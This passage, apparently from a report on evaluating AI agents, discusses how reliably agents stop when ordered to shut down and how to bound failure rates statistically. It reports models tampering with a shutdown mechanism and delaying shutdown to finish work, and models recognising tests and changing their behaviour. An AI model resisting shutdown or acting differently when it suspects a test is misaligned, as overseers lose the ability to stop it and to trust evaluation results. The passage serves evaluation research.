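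Researchers disagree about why some models keep working when told to stop. Some think the models put finishing the task ahead of stopping. Biyani and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to complete unfinished work. Others blame ambiguous instructions. When a model is told both to finish a job and to allow a shutdown, it may be unclear which comes first, or whether the order to stop is genuine.

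The signature check lowered the failure rate for six of the seven models in the table, which supports the second explanation. But the version with the check also gave the models an explicit list of responses that included stopping, and the list may have caused some of the drop. Doubt about the sender also can't explain every failure, because 60.8% of the failures in the developers' sessions came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed one order but put off stopping because its work was "complete and unsubmitted". In 18.5% of the failures in these sessions, the model agreed to stop but picked the option to postpone, so some failures may be harmless misunderstandings.

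The test records only how a model responds to the order to stop. An agent that stopped as told and then restarted by itself when the checks passed would get the same score as one that stayed stopped. A resumption test would have to keep running after the alarm clears.

### How much does a perfect score prove?

Suppose the database agent never resumes prematurely in 300 independent trials with a live fault. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%. To find the highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence, set the chance of 300 successes in a row to 5%:

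$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.01$$

If the company's agents face 1,000 cases a year in which an alarm has cleared but the fault remains, a 1% failure rate would mean ten premature resumptions a year. Running $n$ trials without a failure rules out failure rates above roughly $3/n$, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials.

Only trials in which the fault remains count towards this limit. If the company divides 300 runs equally among the eight versions of batch 40, the fault remains in 150 runs, and even with a perfect record the true rate of premature resumption could still be as high as about 2%. The three models that never failed SAGE's interruption scenarios had 134 runs each, so their true failure rate could be as high as 2.2%.

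The trials must also be independent. Suppose the company gets its 300 trials by running 30 scenarios ten times each, and the results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for judges that share errors, each group of ten counts as about 1.8 independent trials. The whole test then counts as about 55, and the limit rises to around 5%. Running a new scenario therefore provides more evidence than repeating an old one.

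Short tests can also miss failures that develop slowly. When Jia and colleagues extended 180 scenarios from four turns to ten, the unsafe rate rose from 43.3% to 49.4%.

### When the agent suspects a test

All of this assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a test as at work, but it may not if it suspects a test. Biyani and colleagues cite earlier work, including *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that models can recognize tests and change their behaviour.

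An agent that mentions a possible test hasn't necessarily changed its behaviour because of it, but this is hard to check if the agent mentions tests often. Suppose the database agent voiced this suspicion in 90% of 300 trials. Only the other 30 would show how it behaves when it doesn't mention a test, and even if it never failed in those, its failure rate in such trials could still be nearly 10%.

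More realistic tests may help. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models judge how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The programming tasks scored above 0.9 out of 1 even before the order to stop. The developers' sessions scored 0.43 before the order and 0.79 after it, so the order made them look much more like tests. Real sessions from a separate collection averaged 0.81, so the judges couldn't easily distinguish the modified sessions from real work. However, the model under test might detect differences that the judges don't.

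Orders that came late in a developer's session looked less like a test than early ones, with an average score of 0.74 compared with 0.85. So the company could replay long recordings of its own agents' work and add a cleared alarm near the end. The best recordings would be of real pauses whose cause someone later found, because testers can't score a restart without knowing whether the hazard was still there.
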